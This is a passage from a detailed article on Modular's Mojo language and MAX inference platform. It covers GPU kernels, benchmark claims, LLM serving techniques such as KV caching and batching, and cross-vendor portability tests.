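The second line reserves space in the GPU's memory. The third starts 4 blocks of 256 threads, or 1,024 threads for 1,000 numbers, and the `if` in the kernel stops the extra 24 from writing outside the array. The last line waits until the GPU has finished.

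A CUDA programmer would recognise all of this. Mojo has the same threads and blocks, but it uses plain functions and library calls where CUDA has special syntax for marking and starting kernels. *mojo gpu fundamentals*, a skills.sh guide for AI coding agents, matches the two systems almost line by line. Mojo programmers therefore have to write more than Triton programmers, but they have more control over the result.

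The compiler cuts the GPU functions out of the program and compiles them separately. For an Nvidia chip, it produces PTX, Nvidia's low-level instruction language, and stores the text inside the host program, as Chen and Dakkak (2025) explain in *Mojo GPU Compilation*. They say Mojo needs none of the chipmakers' toolkits or libraries. Mojo replaces the upper layers of CUDA but still needs the lowest, Nvidia's driver, to turn PTX into the chip's own instructions.

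Portable source code can also contain a lot of chip-specific code. Zhu and Lattner show the library function that calculates powers of two. It first checks whether the target is an Nvidia GPU, then which number format the program uses, and for some formats whether the chip is from the Hopper generation or later. Each combination leads to a different PTX instruction. The compiler makes these checks, so they don't slow the program down when it runs. Programmers can call the same function on different chips because Modular's library engineers have already written the branches for each one. Godoy and colleagues later measured how well such kernels perform on Nvidia and AMD hardware.

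### The 35,000-fold and 68,000-fold speedups

At the launch, Modular advertised Mojo as up to 35,000 times faster than Python. In September 2023 it raised the figure to 68,000. Both numbers come from a program that draws the Mandelbrot set, a fractal. Each pixel stands for a complex number *c*. The program starts with *z* = 0 and repeats

$$z_{n+1} = z_n^2 + c$$

until *z* is more than 2 away from zero or the program has done 1,000 steps. The number of steps determines the pixel's colour.

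Abdul Dakkak, a compiler engineer at Modular, explained the speedup in three blog posts, starting with *How Mojo gets a 35,000x speedup over Python* (2023). He drew an image of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels on an 88-core Intel server and improved the Mojo program step by step.

| Change to the program | Speed relative to plain Python | Gain from this change |
|---|---|---|
| Compile it with Mojo, with types added | 46 times | 46 times |
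| Simplify the arithmetic | 89 times | 1.9 times |
| Use vector instructions | 527 times | 5.9 times |
| Process four registers' worth of pixels per step | 875 times | 1.7 times |
| Use all 88 cores | 26,194 times | 30 times |
| Share the work more evenly between cores | 68,847 times | 2.6 times |

The first gain comes from compilation. Python's interpreter has to check the type of every number and create a new object for every result, while compiled code does the arithmetic directly. The simpler arithmetic avoids a square root by comparing the squared distance with 4. Dakkak made that change only in the Mojo version, so that gain is due more to the program than to the language.

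The vector instructions worked on eight 64-bit numbers at a time, so in theory they could have made the program 8 times faster. The actual speedup was smaller, partly because neighbouring pixels need different numbers of steps and the program has to continue until the last of the eight has finished. In the second post, Dakkak increased each core's throughput by giving it several registers' worth of pixels at once.

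Using 88 cores at first made the program only 30 times faster. Each core received an equal share of the rows, but rows through the middle of the fractal take far longer to compute than those at the edge, so many cores sat idle. Dividing the work into smaller portions solved most of this problem. Vector processing contributed a factor of about 10 to the total speedup, and using multiple cores contributed the largest factor, about 79. On one core, Mojo was 875 times faster than Python.

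The rise from 35,000 to 68,000 came mostly from a machine with more cores rather than from changes to Mojo. Dakkak writes in the third post that the 32-core machine used for the launch test was no longer available, so he used one with 88 cores. Plain Python ran on a single core in both tests, so the extra cores did not make it faster.

Plain Python was also a weak baseline because few people use it for heavy calculation. They call libraries written in C or C++, so practical gains should be smaller, as jmkopper (2023) pointed out in *Benchmarking Mojo, Julia, and Python + NumPy*. Dakkak did test NumPy, the standard library for arrays, and found it only 5 times faster than plain Python. But NumPy is poorly suited to the Mandelbrot set, because it works on whole arrays and every pixel needs a different number of steps. Results also depend on how the NumPy code is written. *Mandelbrot, Mojo,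 Numpy and Numba* (2025), on the blog Newton Excel Bach, reported that NumPy was at first up to 2 times slower than plain Python, then 3 to 4 times faster after a rewrite.

A compiled language would have been a more useful comparison. C++ and Rust programs can use the same cores and vector instructions as Mojo, but the three posts contain no timings for either language. Numba compiles ordinary Python functions, and in *Mojo: Head-to-Head with Python and Numba*, Maxim Saplin (2023) asked whether Mojo would still look so fast without 88 cores and a perfectly parallel task.

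Dakkak said he chose the Mandelbrot problem because it is "pure compute", with almost no data to move, and divides easily among cores. Much AI inference is limited by memory, so the result is weak evidence of Mojo's speed there. The posts do support the narrower claim that a programmer can start from Python-like code and use the processor's vector units and all its cores without changing languages. Modular's matrix-multiplication tests were better evidence of Mojo's speed because they compared it with libraries that experts had tuned.

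### The promise of a Python superset

The first users tried Mojo in an online playground with limited enrolment. Modular released a Linux version in September 2023 and a Mac version in October. By then, the company counted 150,000 users.

Much of the early interest came from the promise that Mojo would be a superset of Python, so that every Python program would also be a valid Mojo program. A commenter on Hacker News later recalled that Modular's documentation in December 2023 called this a long-term goal and said it meant making Mojo "compatible with existing Python programs". This would have let developers move their code to Mojo first and speed it up later.

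Saplin first concluded that the downloadable version of Mojo was "a completely different language", in which standard Python would not compile. Modular tried to make Mojo more compatible with Python by adding a type called `object`, which could hold any value, like a Python variable. Lattner writes in the forum post *Mojo as a Python superset* that the team built `object` before the type system was ready and "in entirely the wrong way". It led to a stream of reports about bugs that the engineers couldn't fix. Lattner concluded that Modular should finish the type system first, to avoid "a false promise of compatibility".

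Modular made the retreat official by revising its roadmap to say that Mojo "may or may not evolve into a full superset of Python" and that "it's okay if it doesn't". In *Mojo is now open source*, Simon Willison (2026) dates the change to around August 2025. The roadmap puts classes, inheritance and untyped variables in the third and last phase of development, which has no date. Modular also notes there that AI coding tools already help translate Python into Mojo. If they do this well, companies have less need for a language that runs their old Python code unchanged.

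Lattner still calls making Mojo a superset of Python a goal. He thinks people take the word "superset" too literally, since programmers call C++ a superset of C although some C programs don't compile as C++. But Mojo is further from Python than C++ is from C, because most C programs need few changes to compile as C++, while Mojo still lacks classes.

Technical limits may also keep Mojo from becoming a full superset of Python. In *Fn deprication as a Python superset*, a forum discussion from March 2026, one participant called the goal "mostly aspirational" and doubted that anyone could fully merge Python with a statically typed language. Many Python libraries contain C code, and a compiler often can't tell whether that code is safe to run in several threads. NumPy and similar libraries also depend on the internal interface of the standard Python interpreter. To run them unchanged, Modular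 would have to rebuild most of that interpreter, even though Mojo can already call the existing one.

### A free language with a closed compiler

Mojo was free to download, but at first Modular did not release its source code. In the project's README, Modular argued that a "small, tight-knit group of engineers with a shared vision" could move faster than a community. Lattner expressed the same view when he remarked that consensus kills research. As late as May 2026, a Hacker News commenter wrote that Mojo's compatibility with Python was "a moot point" while the code was closed, because most Python developers would avoid the language.

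Modular said at the LLVM developers' meeting in October 2023 that it would start to open-source Mojo that year, but the first open-source release came in March 2024. The company then published core parts of the standard library under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence and began to accept changes from outsiders. This opened up more of the language than it would have in other languages, because Mojo's library defines even its integers and vectors. Outsiders could now read and change the code that adds two numbers, though they still needed Modular's closed compiler to run it.

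Sources conflict on when Modular open-sourced the rest of Mojo's standard library. Modular's *What's next for Mojo* (2025), a roadmap for the first half of that year, lists that code and the MAX kernels as already released. FOSS Force's *Modular's Got Its 'Mojo' Working Fully Open Source* (2026) dates the opening of the whole library to January 2026. The compiler remained closed until August 2026.

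Lattner's wish to avoid slow debates is a reason to refuse outside contributions, but a company can refuse them and still publish its code. Modular did this in August 2026, when it released the compiler and said it would accept outside changes later. It could have done the same in 2023. Users could then have inspected the compiler and maintained it if the company failed, though competitors could have studied it too.

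### From the December 2025 roadmap to the beta

The frequent changes were hard on users. Early versions of Mojo used `let` to declare values that would stay the same and `var` for values that could change, but Modular removed `let` in 2024. Modular's *The path to Mojo 1.0*, published on 5 December 2025, admitted that the pace of change had made it difficult to build larger projects.

Modular planned to release Mojo 1.0 during 2026, once the language was good enough for writing fast CPU and GPU code. Packages that used only the stable parts of the library should then keep working in all later 1.x versions. Modular left out several features that general programmers had asked for, including a full system for asynchronous code, which lets a program do other work while it waits for data, and private fields, which outside code can't access. Adding private fields would break existing programs, so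 they would have to wait for Mojo 2.0. The company planned for one compiler to accept both versions, so developers could move one package at a time and avoid a split like the one between Python 2 and Python 3. It also repeated its promise to make the compiler open source.

Modular wanted to settle how programmers declare functions before it could promise stability. Mojo had two keywords for this. `def` was meant to behave like Python, where any function may raise an error without declaring that it can. `fn` was stricter and required that declaration. Over time the two became almost identical. In early 2026, Modular's *Proposal* to remove `fn` suggested keeping only `def` and giving it the stricter behaviour of `fn`.

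Mojo code would then look more like Python, but its functions would behave less like Python's. For example, a Python function that converts text to a number can fail if the text contains letters. In Mojo, its author would now have to add `raises` to the first line for the program to compile. One forum member pointed out that this would affect a vast number of existing Python functions. The same member noted that in May 2025 the core team had defended `def` as the part of the language reserved for compatibility. Others preferred to keep `fn`, partly because it let readers see at a glance that the code was not Python.

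Modular replied that it had reserved `def` for Python's behaviour too early and could invent another keyword, such as `pdef`, if it ever needed one. Supporters added that a more dynamic Mojo was years away and that the change would be less disruptive before version 1.0 than after it. Modular deprecated `fn` in March 2026, and by June the compiler rejected it, according to NewReleases' *github modular/modular max/v26.4.0*.

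The beta of Mojo 1.0 came out on 7 May 2026. Modular (2026) described the language as "feature complete" in *Modular 26.3*, with polishing still to do. New features included safer closures (functions that can use variables from the surrounding code) and conditional traits, which can, for example, make a list copyable only if its elements are. The release also introduced `TileTensor`, a type for GPU kernels that records how an array is arranged in memory. The compiler can then check index calculations that programmers previously had to get right by hand.

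Mojo also moved to its own website, mojolang.org, which separated its documentation from MAX's. Modular said it aimed to finish version 1.0 by autumn, and it finished in August, after Qualcomm had bought the company.

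## MAX, from a CPU engine to a platform for serving large models, 2023 to spring 2026

Modular uses Mojo mainly in MAX, its inference software. The company announced MAX at its first developer conference on 4 December 2023. According to Modular's *Key announcements from ModCon 2023* (2023), it consisted of Mojo; MAX Engine, which was the new name for the inference engine from the May launch; and MAX Serving, which connected the engine to existing server software. At first, MAX ran customers' existing models on CPUs. By spring 2026 it was a system for serving large language models on GPUs, and Modular had replaced much of the original design.

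### From CPUs to GPUs

At the conference, Modular also announced a preview of support for Nvidia GPUs. Johnson and Prasanna (2023) explained in *Modular to bring NVIDIA Accelerated Computing to the MAX Platform* that Mojo would rely on CUDA to program them. But the version developers could download in February 2024 ran only on Intel, AMD and Arm CPUs. It accepted models from PyTorch, TensorFlow and ONNX, a common format for exchanging models, and customers had to change only a few lines of code to use it. Modular promised up to 5 times the speed of the original frameworks in *Announcing MAX Developer Edition Preview* (2024).

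Modular gradually stopped running other frameworks' models directly. In May 2024 it removed TensorFlow support for everyone except enterprise customers. Few new models used TensorFlow, and removing it cut the package's size by more than half, according to Modular's *What's new*. In June 2025 the company removed support for TorchScript, a format for saved PyTorch models.

Modular's engineers instead rewrote popular models for MAX, beginning with Meta's Llama family. The Llama code also works with more than 20,000 variants on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In the December 2024 release, MAX could run other language models through PyTorch, but it had no optimised versions of them.

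Lattner told Latent Space that once the CPU engine worked, the team wanted to prove its technology on GPUs with "a really hard benchmark" and chose serving large language models. Modular released a preview of the result on 17 December 2024, a year after first announcing GPU support.

By then Modular had dropped the plan to build on CUDA's libraries. Its engineers had written all of MAX's GPU kernels in Mojo, so the only Nvidia software users needed was the driver.

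Leaving out the CUDA toolkit made MAX much smaller. Modular's *Introducing MAX 24.6* (2024) gives the size of its container, the package that a company installs on a server, as under 3.7 gigabytes, compared with 10.6 for vLLM's. Modular later advertised a container of about 1 gigabyte. The 2024 post gives a similar size for a compressed version without PyTorch, so the advertised figure should not be compared with vLLM's 10.6 gigabytes, which is uncompressed.

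### From a prompt to an answer

Suppose a company runs a chatbot on one Nvidia H100 with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. MAX's server accepts users' questions in the format OpenAI's service uses, so the company can switch to MAX without rewriting its application. MAX splits the text into tokens, and a separate process runs the model on them.

The model first processes the whole prompt in a phase called prefill. Each layer calculates two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. Attention compares a token with the keys of earlier tokens and mixes their values according to how well the keys match. The server saves all the keys and values in GPU memory, in a store called the KV cache.

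At the end of prefill, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and the server uses the scores to pick the first token of the answer. A setting called temperature controls how often the server picks a token other than the most likely one.

The model then generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, in a phase called decode. At each step it processes only the newest token, because the cache already holds the keys and values of the earlier ones. Without the cache, the model would have to reprocess the entire conversation for every new token. The server sends tokens to the user as they appear, and stops when the model produces an end marker or the answer reaches a maximum length.

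Prefill of a long prompt is compute-bound, while decode for a single user is memory-bound. Each token requires about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 16 billion operations in total. A prompt of 1,000 tokens requires 16 trillion operations, which take at least 16 milliseconds at the H100's peak speed. Reading the parameters from memory takes about 5 milliseconds, and the GPU can use them for all 1,000 tokens at once.

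### Why servers group their users

In 16-bit numbers, each parameter takes up 2 bytes, so the model takes up 16 gigabytes. The GPU has to read all of it for each decode step. At the H100's memory speed, this sets a minimum time per token:

$$\frac{8 \times 10^9 \times 2\ \text{bytes}}{3.35 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes per second}} \approx 4.8\ \text{milliseconds}$$

A single user therefore gets at most about 209 tokens a second, however fast the chip's arithmetic is. The arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

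When the GPU serves 32 users as a group, it reads the parameters only once per step, but it also has to read 32 KV caches, one for each conversation. For each token, Llama 3.1 8B stores 1,024 numbers for the key and 1,024 for the value in each of its 32 layers. At 2 bytes per number, that comes to 131,072 bytes per token, or about 0.26 gigabytes for a conversation of 2,000 tokens. The table shows the resulting limits if every user has a conversation of that length.

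| Users in the batch | Data read per step | Minimum time per step | Tokens per second, all users | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.3 GB | 4.9 ms | 206 | 206 |
| 8 | 18.1 GB | 5.4 ms | 1,480 | 185 |
| 32 | 24.4 GB | 7.3 ms | 4,400 | 137 |
| 128 | 49.6 GB | 14.8 ms | 8,650 | 68 |

Real servers are slower than this but follow the same pattern. With 32 users instead of one, the GPU produces about 21 times as many tokens for the same hourly cost, so each token costs about 95% less. Each user waits only 50% longer per token. Going from 32 to 128 users only doubles the output, because the caches now make up most of the data, and also doubles the wait.

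Modular reported a speed of 3,860 tokens a second for its December 2024 release, running Llama 3.1 on Nvidia's A100. The A100's memory is slower than the H100's, so under the limits above, even the smallest Llama 3.1 model could not have exceeded 209 tokens a second for one user in 16-bit numbers. MAX must therefore have been serving at least 19 requests at once.

A company can also shrink the model. In March 2025, Modular added GPU support for GPTQ, a method that stores most parameters in 4 bits each. GPTQ reduces Llama 3.1 8B from about 16 gigabytes to 5, which would raise the limit for a single user to about 670 tokens a second. But lower precision can make a model's answers worse.

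### How MAX keeps the batch full

MAX uses continuous batching, which adds new requests to the batch as they arrive and removes each one when it finishes. If a server instead waited until it had 32 requests, the first user would have to wait for the last to arrive, and each short answer would leave an empty place in the batch when it finished. MAX also stores the prompts end to end instead of padding them to the same length.

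Processing one user's long prompt, a step called prefill, can interrupt the answers being generated for other users. To address this, Modular in March 2025 added chunked prefill, which splits a long prompt into pieces, and in-flight batching, which runs prompt processing and token generation in the same step.

Memory for the KV cache usually limits batch size. An H100 with 80 gigabytes has about 64 left once the model is loaded, enough for roughly 488,000 tokens, or 244 conversations of 2,000 tokens each. But the length of a conversation isn't known in advance, and a server that reserved room for 16,000 tokens per user could fit only 30 users.

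PagedAttention, a technique from vLLM, solves this by dividing the cache into small blocks and assigning them as a conversation grows. MAX did not have it until a February 2025 release, which also added prefix caching. Prefix caching lets requests that begin with the same text, such as a company's standard instructions, share the blocks for that text and skip part of the prefill.

The server must still avoid accepting too many users. According to Modular's *v26.1 (2026-01-29)* (2026), since January 2026 MAX has by default accepted a new prompt only if the cache would remain less than 95% full or if no other request is active. The remaining space lets existing conversations grow. A company can raise the threshold to fit more users, but MAX will then run out of space and interrupt requests more often.

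### Building a model in Python

Developers describe a model to MAX as a graph of operations and the data that flows between them. Modular's *Graph overview* explains that MAX does not calculate anything while a developer's code builds the graph. MAX then compiles the whole graph, and the server runs the compiled version for every request.

Modular originally wanted developers to build these graphs in Mojo. In February 2024 it told them they could eventually remove Python from their production systems. It added a Python interface that September, and its own engineers came to use only that. In May 2025 the company deprecated the Mojo interface, which had fallen behind, and removed it a month later. Lattner told Latent Space that AI developers already wrote kernels in one language and models in Python, and that Modular had accepted this: "don't fix what ain't broken". Most of MAX's serving layer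 is also in Python, but Python does not control each operation of a compiled model, unlike in ordinary PyTorch.

Graphs are hard to debug because a developer can't inspect intermediate values before the model runs. PyTorch avoids this with eager execution, in which each line calculates its result immediately. On 29 January 2026, Modular made a similar interface the main way to build models in MAX. A developer could test a model line by line, then call `model.compile()` to turn it into a single optimised graph (Modular, 2026). The eager mode still builds and runs small graphs internally, which makes it too slow for production.

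Modular's documentation later labeled the eager interface "experimental" again. Modular's *Model development overview* describes the older graph interface as the stable one that every production model uses. In August 2026 the company was still adapting models to the newer style. MAX had therefore become easier to experiment with, but a developer who wanted to serve a model still had to learn an interface different from PyTorch's.

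In spring 2026, the 26.2 release also introduced image generation, and Modular's *MAX 26.3 / Mojo 1.0.0b1* announced video generation and a new interface for dividing a model among several GPUs.

### The graph compiler

Feras Boulala, an engineer at Modular, explained the graph compiler at the LLVM developers' meeting in October 2025. *MAX's JIT Graph Compiler* (Boulala, 2025) uses the example of a matrix multiplication followed by adding a bias and applying ReLU. Three separate kernels would read or write the result matrix in main memory five times. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of 32-bit numbers, this takes at least 100 microseconds on an H100. A single merged kernel writes the matrix once, in 20 microseconds.

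MAX merges the operations in several steps:

1. The compiler represents the model in an MLIR dialect with only 135 basic operations, and simplifies it where it can.
2. It reads the declaration of the Mojo kernel for each operation. This tells it what the inputs and outputs are and whether the kernel allows merging.
3. It combines the addition and ReLU into a small function and gives this function to the matrix-multiplication kernel. Whenever the kernel finishes a number, it calls the function, which adds the bias, applies ReLU and stores the result.
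4. It plans where each piece of data will go in memory, and compiles the merged kernels for the chip in the server.

Modular's engineers therefore need only one matrix-multiplication kernel instead of a separate version for every combination of later steps. If outside developers write a new operation in Mojo with a suitable declaration, MAX can merge it with others just as it does its own.

However, the compiler does not analyse the code inside kernels. It can attach simple operations before or after a kernel, but it cannot generate a new algorithm such as FlashAttention, which reorganises the calculation itself. Experts still have to write those kernels. Boulala presented this as a deliberate choice, arguing that compilers designed to automate everything cover many models but often produce slow or unpredictable code. Lattner criticised XLA and TVM on similar grounds. Boulala listed larger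 merged kernels, or "megakernels", as future work.

Compilation also delays a model's first start. In early 2025, MAX needed about 80 seconds to compile Llama 3.1 8B for four GPUs, or 57 seconds when it could reuse kernels from an earlier version of the model. MAX saves the compiled model, so later starts are faster. The compile time weakens Lattner's claim that MAX servers start quickly because the container is small, at least when the server has not compiled the model before.

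### The kernels and their publication

MAX's kernels use Mojo's compile-time parameters to cover many variants of an operation. In attention, for example, models differ in how they store the KV cache, how they represent a token's position and which earlier tokens they allow a token to use. A mask, usually a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, specifies which tokens are allowed. A prompt of 8,000 tokens would need 64 million entries. MAX can instead give the attention kernel a short function that computes each entry from the two tokens' positions without storing the table. Developers can combine different masks and cache layouts without rewriting the kernel.

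On 6 May 2025, Modular published these kernels under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, together with MAX's serving library and the rest of Mojo's standard library. FOSS Force's date of January 2026 for the standard library's release is therefore too late. Modular (2025) said it had made public more than 450,000 lines of code in total, and believed this was the largest release of CPU and GPU kernels ever.

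Modular began accepting outside contributions to the kernels in June 2025. One volunteer added support for Turing, an older generation of Nvidia GPUs that Modular had not considered worth its own time. Another, Sören Brunk, added Qwen3 embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for search. According to Modular, his implementation matched vLLM's throughput.

The publication let engineers study and change the code that does the calculations, which they can't do with cuBLAS, though they still needed Modular's closed compiler to run it. By January 2026 Modular had also opened the Python interface and the code for its models, but its list of open components did not include the graph compiler. MAX as a whole had a separate licence that limited some commercial uses.

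### Mammoth and groups of servers

On 10 June 2025, Modular released a public preview of Mammoth, formerly called MAX Inference Cluster, which distributes requests across the many GPUs that a large service needs. It works with Kubernetes, the standard open-source software for managing programs across many servers. A company specifies which models to run, and Mammoth assigns them to Nvidia or AMD GPUs and adds or removes copies as demand changes.

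Ordinary load balancers send each request to the next or least busy server. This works badly for chatbots, because a follow-up question may go to a server that does not have the conversation's KV cache and must process the whole conversation again. With ten servers and random assignment, a follow-up would reach a different server nine times out of ten. Mammoth's router also takes into account which servers hold the relevant cache. Modular's *Introducing Mammoth* (2025) reports that this more than doubled throughput for conversations with several turns. The gain would be smaller for services whose users ask only one question.

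Modular continued to develop the router. *Why LLM Inference Needs a New Kind of Router* (Deshpande, Dhillon and colleagues, 2026) describes a data structure that takes microseconds to find the servers holding a user's cache. A company can also combine routing rules, for example to prefer a server with the right cache unless that server already has too many requests.

Mammoth can also run prefill and decode on separate GPUs, so that long prompts don't slow down other users' answers. Prefill needs fast arithmetic and decode needs fast memory, so a company could use a different chip for each. But the servers must copy the KV cache from one GPU to another, which requires a fast network. For a 2,000-token prompt with Llama 3.1 8B, the cache is 262 megabytes.

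None of this was unique to Modular. Nvidia's *Deploying Disaggregated LLM Inference Workloads on Kubernetes* recommends the same separation, and the company's open-source tool Grove coordinates the parts of such a service. Mammoth differed mainly in that it could treat GPUs from competing makers as one pool. By May 2026, Modular presented its cluster software as a layer of Modular Cloud, its hosted service (Dakkak, 2026, *The Modular Platform*).

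### MAX and its free rivals

Companies could already serve language models with free software. vLLM, the most common choice, began as an academic project at Berkeley. SGLang, which also has roots there, focuses more narrowly on speed. Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM runs only on Nvidia's GPUs. All three use a KV cache and continuous batching, and Modular borrowed freely from them. MAX first organised its prefix cache as a tree, as SGLang does, then switched in May 2025 to vLLM's method, a table of hashes, which needed less CPU time.

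MAX differs from vLLM mainly in how its layers fit together. vLLM combines a Python scheduler, PyTorch models and kernels from many sources. Spheron, a company that rents out GPUs, argues that a compiler can't merge operations across these parts, whereas MAX's compiler handles the whole model and all its kernels.

The argument is reasonable, but it exaggerates vLLM's disadvantage. vLLM can use PyTorch's compiler to merge many simple operations, and FlashAttention's handwritten code already merges the most important ones. A single design probably helps Modular more when it has to support a new chip or number format, because its engineers control every layer. Lattner said the engineers had written fast kernels for the H100, including attention, in less than two months.

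MAX's first GPU release lacked several features that vLLM's users took for granted. Modular added most of them within six months.

| Feature | MAX in December 2024 | When Modular added it |
|---|---|---|
| PagedAttention | Missing | February 2025 |
| Function calling, which lets a model use other software | Missing | February 2025 |
| Structured output, which forces answers into a set format | Missing | February 2025, on GPUs only |
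| Models spread over several GPUs | One GPU at a time | March 2025 |
| Kernels tuned for the H100 | Missing | March 2025 |
| Temperature and other sampling settings | Ignored | Expanded in June 2025 |
| AMD GPUs | Missing | June 2025 |

Speculative decoding took longer. In this technique, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them all in one step, so the large model reads its parameters less often. Modular's May 2025 release notes described the feature as still in development, but a month later Lattner (2025), in *How is Modular Democratizing AI Compute?*, listed it among the tasks that MAX handled.

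Lattner was more candid on Latent Space that June, saying MAX was "not as good as something like vLLM" because it lacked some features and supported only Nvidia and AMD accelerators. vLLM also listed support for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Inferentia chips. Lattner objected that vLLM's demos often failed on anything other than Nvidia hardware, and said Modular preferred to support fewer chips reliably. His objection has since weakened for AMD, where vLLM now uses the portable Triton attention kernel from IBM's team by default.

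He also called MAX "more open source" than vLLM, because vLLM depends on closed Nvidia libraries. This is misleading. vLLM's own code is fully open, and it can use open kernels in place of many of Nvidia's. MAX did not use Nvidia's libraries, but it needed Modular's closed compilers to run.

MAX initially offered few reasons to switch for a company that used only Nvidia GPUs and common models. Its first GPU release only matched vLLM's throughput, by Modular's own account, and vLLM had more features and a larger community. MAX was more attractive to companies that wanted to mix chips or write unusual kernels. Few companies had tested it on a large scale. As late as August 2026, NAND Research's *Modular ModCon 2026* (2026) described Nvidia's software as "far more mature" and Modular's production record as thin outside a few prominent customers.

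## Tests of portability across chips, 2024 to June 2026

From June 2025, companies could run MAX on both Nvidia and AMD GPUs, so outsiders could start to check whether Modular had achieved hardware portability. Modular set itself a high standard in a series on kernel design, where it rejected the common view that engineers can have only two of performance, productivity and portability.

Portability can refer to three claims. The easiest to meet is that the same source code runs correctly on another maker's chip. It is harder to make that code run about as fast as code written for the chip. The third claim is about how many engineers and how much time it takes to add support for a chip. Slow generic code can run everywhere, and a large team can make a program fast everywhere by rewriting its kernels for each chip. Modular promised to avoid both the slow code and the rewriting.

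Modular's *Achieving State-of-the-Art Performance on AMD MI355* (Sharpe, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's first days with AMD's MI355X GPU in September 2025. MAX installed and ran without changes, but its matrix multiplication reached only 77% of the speed of hipBLASLt, AMD's own library. After a day of adjustments for one matrix size, it reached 103%.

### Which GPUs Modular supported, and when

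Modular added support for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs in December 2024 and for AMD's in June 2025. Its *v25.4 (2025-06-18)* (2025) announced official support for AMD's MI300X and MI325X, "using the same code and container" as on Nvidia's GPUs. According to Modular's community newsletter, the same release added support for consumer cards, including Nvidia's from the RTX 2060 to the 5090 and two generations of AMD's Radeon line.

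In September 2025, Modular (2025) announced tuned kernels for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, along with support for the MI355X and its first support for the GPUs in Apple's computers. The announcement used the slogan "Write once, run anywhere". But developers could run only the first seven of Modular's GPU programming exercises on Apple's GPUs, and MAX could not yet run a whole language model on them.

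A month before the sale to Qualcomm, Dakkak still described MAX as running on CPUs and on Nvidia and AMD GPUs. His description did not include TPUs, Trainium or Qualcomm's own accelerators.

### The Oak Ridge study

Godoy and colleagues ran the most thorough outside test of Mojo on GPUs. They used a development version of Mojo from 25 June 2025, a week after Modular made AMD support official, so their AMD results reflect an early stage of that support.

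The team wrote four scientific workloads in Mojo and ran the same code on Nvidia's H100 and AMD's MI300A. They compared it with versions written in CUDA for the H100 and in HIP for the MI300A. They ran each test at least 100 times, discarded the first run and did not tune the Mojo code for either chip.

The seven-point stencil simulates how a quantity such as heat spreads through a three-dimensional grid by calculating each cell's new value from the cell and its six neighbours. BabelStream performs five simple operations on long arrays. miniBUDE estimates how strongly a drug molecule binds to a protein. The Hartree-Fock program approximates the behaviour of electrons in a group of helium atoms.

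The table gives Mojo's speed divided by the speed of the chipmaker's version, so 1.00 means that they were equally fast.

| Workload | Case | H100, relative to CUDA | MI300A, relative to HIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-point stencil | 32-bit numbers | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| Seven-point stencil | 64-bit numbers | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| BabelStream | Copy | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| BabelStream | Multiply | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| BabelStream | Add | 1.01 | 1.00 |
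| BabelStream | Triad | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| BabelStream | Dot product | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| miniBUDE | 8 molecule positions per thread, groups of 8 threads | 0.82 | 0.38 |
| miniBUDE | 4 positions per thread, groups of 64 threads | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Hartree-Fock | 64 atoms | 2.33 | 0.008 |
| Hartree-Fock | 128 atoms | 2.52 | 0.008 |
| Hartree-Fock | 256 atoms | 2.52 | 0.007 |
| Hartree-Fock | 1,024 atoms | 0.017 | No result |

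The study strongly supports the claim that one source can run on both makers' chips, since all four programs did. The team describes most of the porting as straightforward. One exception was a data structure in miniBUDE that Mojo could not yet place in GPU memory, so the team had to store its contents as a plain array.

Mojo's relative speed depended on the type of workload. It matched HIP in every memory-bound test and came within 22% of CUDA. Other portable systems have often done worse. *High-Performance Portable GPU Primitives for Arbitrary Types and Operators in Julia* (2026) surveys earlier research that measured losses of 5–30% against chip-specific code and, in one case, programs that ran 2 to 3 times slower than CUDA. In the compute-bound tests, Mojo's results ranged from excellent to unusable.

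### Why Mojo matched the memory-bound baselines

BabelStream's triad shows why a new compiler can equal an old one on such work. For each position in three arrays, it calculates

$$a_i = b_i + s \times c_i$$

where *s* is a fixed number. A 64-bit number takes up 8 bytes. The GPU therefore reads 16 bytes and writes 8, which makes 24 bytes for only two operations, one multiplication and one addition.

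The arrays in the study had 33,554,432 positions each, so the triad moves about 805 megabytes and performs 67 million operations. At the peak speeds that the team lists for its H100, moving the data takes at least 206 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 2.2 microseconds. On the MI300A, the times are 152 and 1.1 microseconds. Even if code from Mojo's compiler did the arithmetic ten times slower than code from Nvidia's, the chip could still finish it while the data was moving.

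Both compilers only have to issue the same reads and writes, which is easy when each thread handles one position. In the team's profile of Add, which also moves 24 bytes per position, Mojo took 264 microseconds and CUDA 269.

The stencil is also memory-bound, but seven calculations use each cell's value, so the kernel rereads most values from the chip's caches, and the extra instructions around those reads begin to affect performance. In the 64-bit test, Mojo's version used 24 registers per thread, compared with 21 for CUDA, and kept the arithmetic units 81% busy, compared with 52%, to produce the same result.

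In BabelStream's dot product, threads have to combine their results into a single sum, and the best way to divide that work depends on the chip. The CUDA version calculates the division from the number of processors on the Nvidia GPU. The team gave the Mojo version a compromise that suited both makers' chips, and it ran 22% slower than the CUDA version. At least part of that gap therefore comes from leaving out chip-specific tuning, not from Mojo's compiler.

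### Fast-math and atomic operations

miniBUDE does a lot of arithmetic on little data, so its speed depends on how good the compiler's arithmetic is. CUDA and HIP have an option called fast-math, which lets the compiler bend the strict rules for rounding. It can then replace a division with a quick approximation, for example, or add numbers in a more convenient order. Mojo had no such option.

On the H100, Mojo's speed mostly fell between CUDA's speeds with and without fast-math, so Mojo's lack of a fast-math option could explain the gap. It cannot explain all of the gap on AMD, where Mojo was slower than HIP even when HIP ran without fast-math. The team still attributes the differences in compute-bound kernels mainly to fast-math.

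The Hartree-Fock program depends on atomic operations. When several threads add to the same number in memory, one thread can overwrite another's result. An atomic addition prevents this by making each thread finish reading, adding and writing before the next one starts. Each step of the program's main loop performs six atomic operations on two shared tables, so threads spend much of their time waiting for each other.

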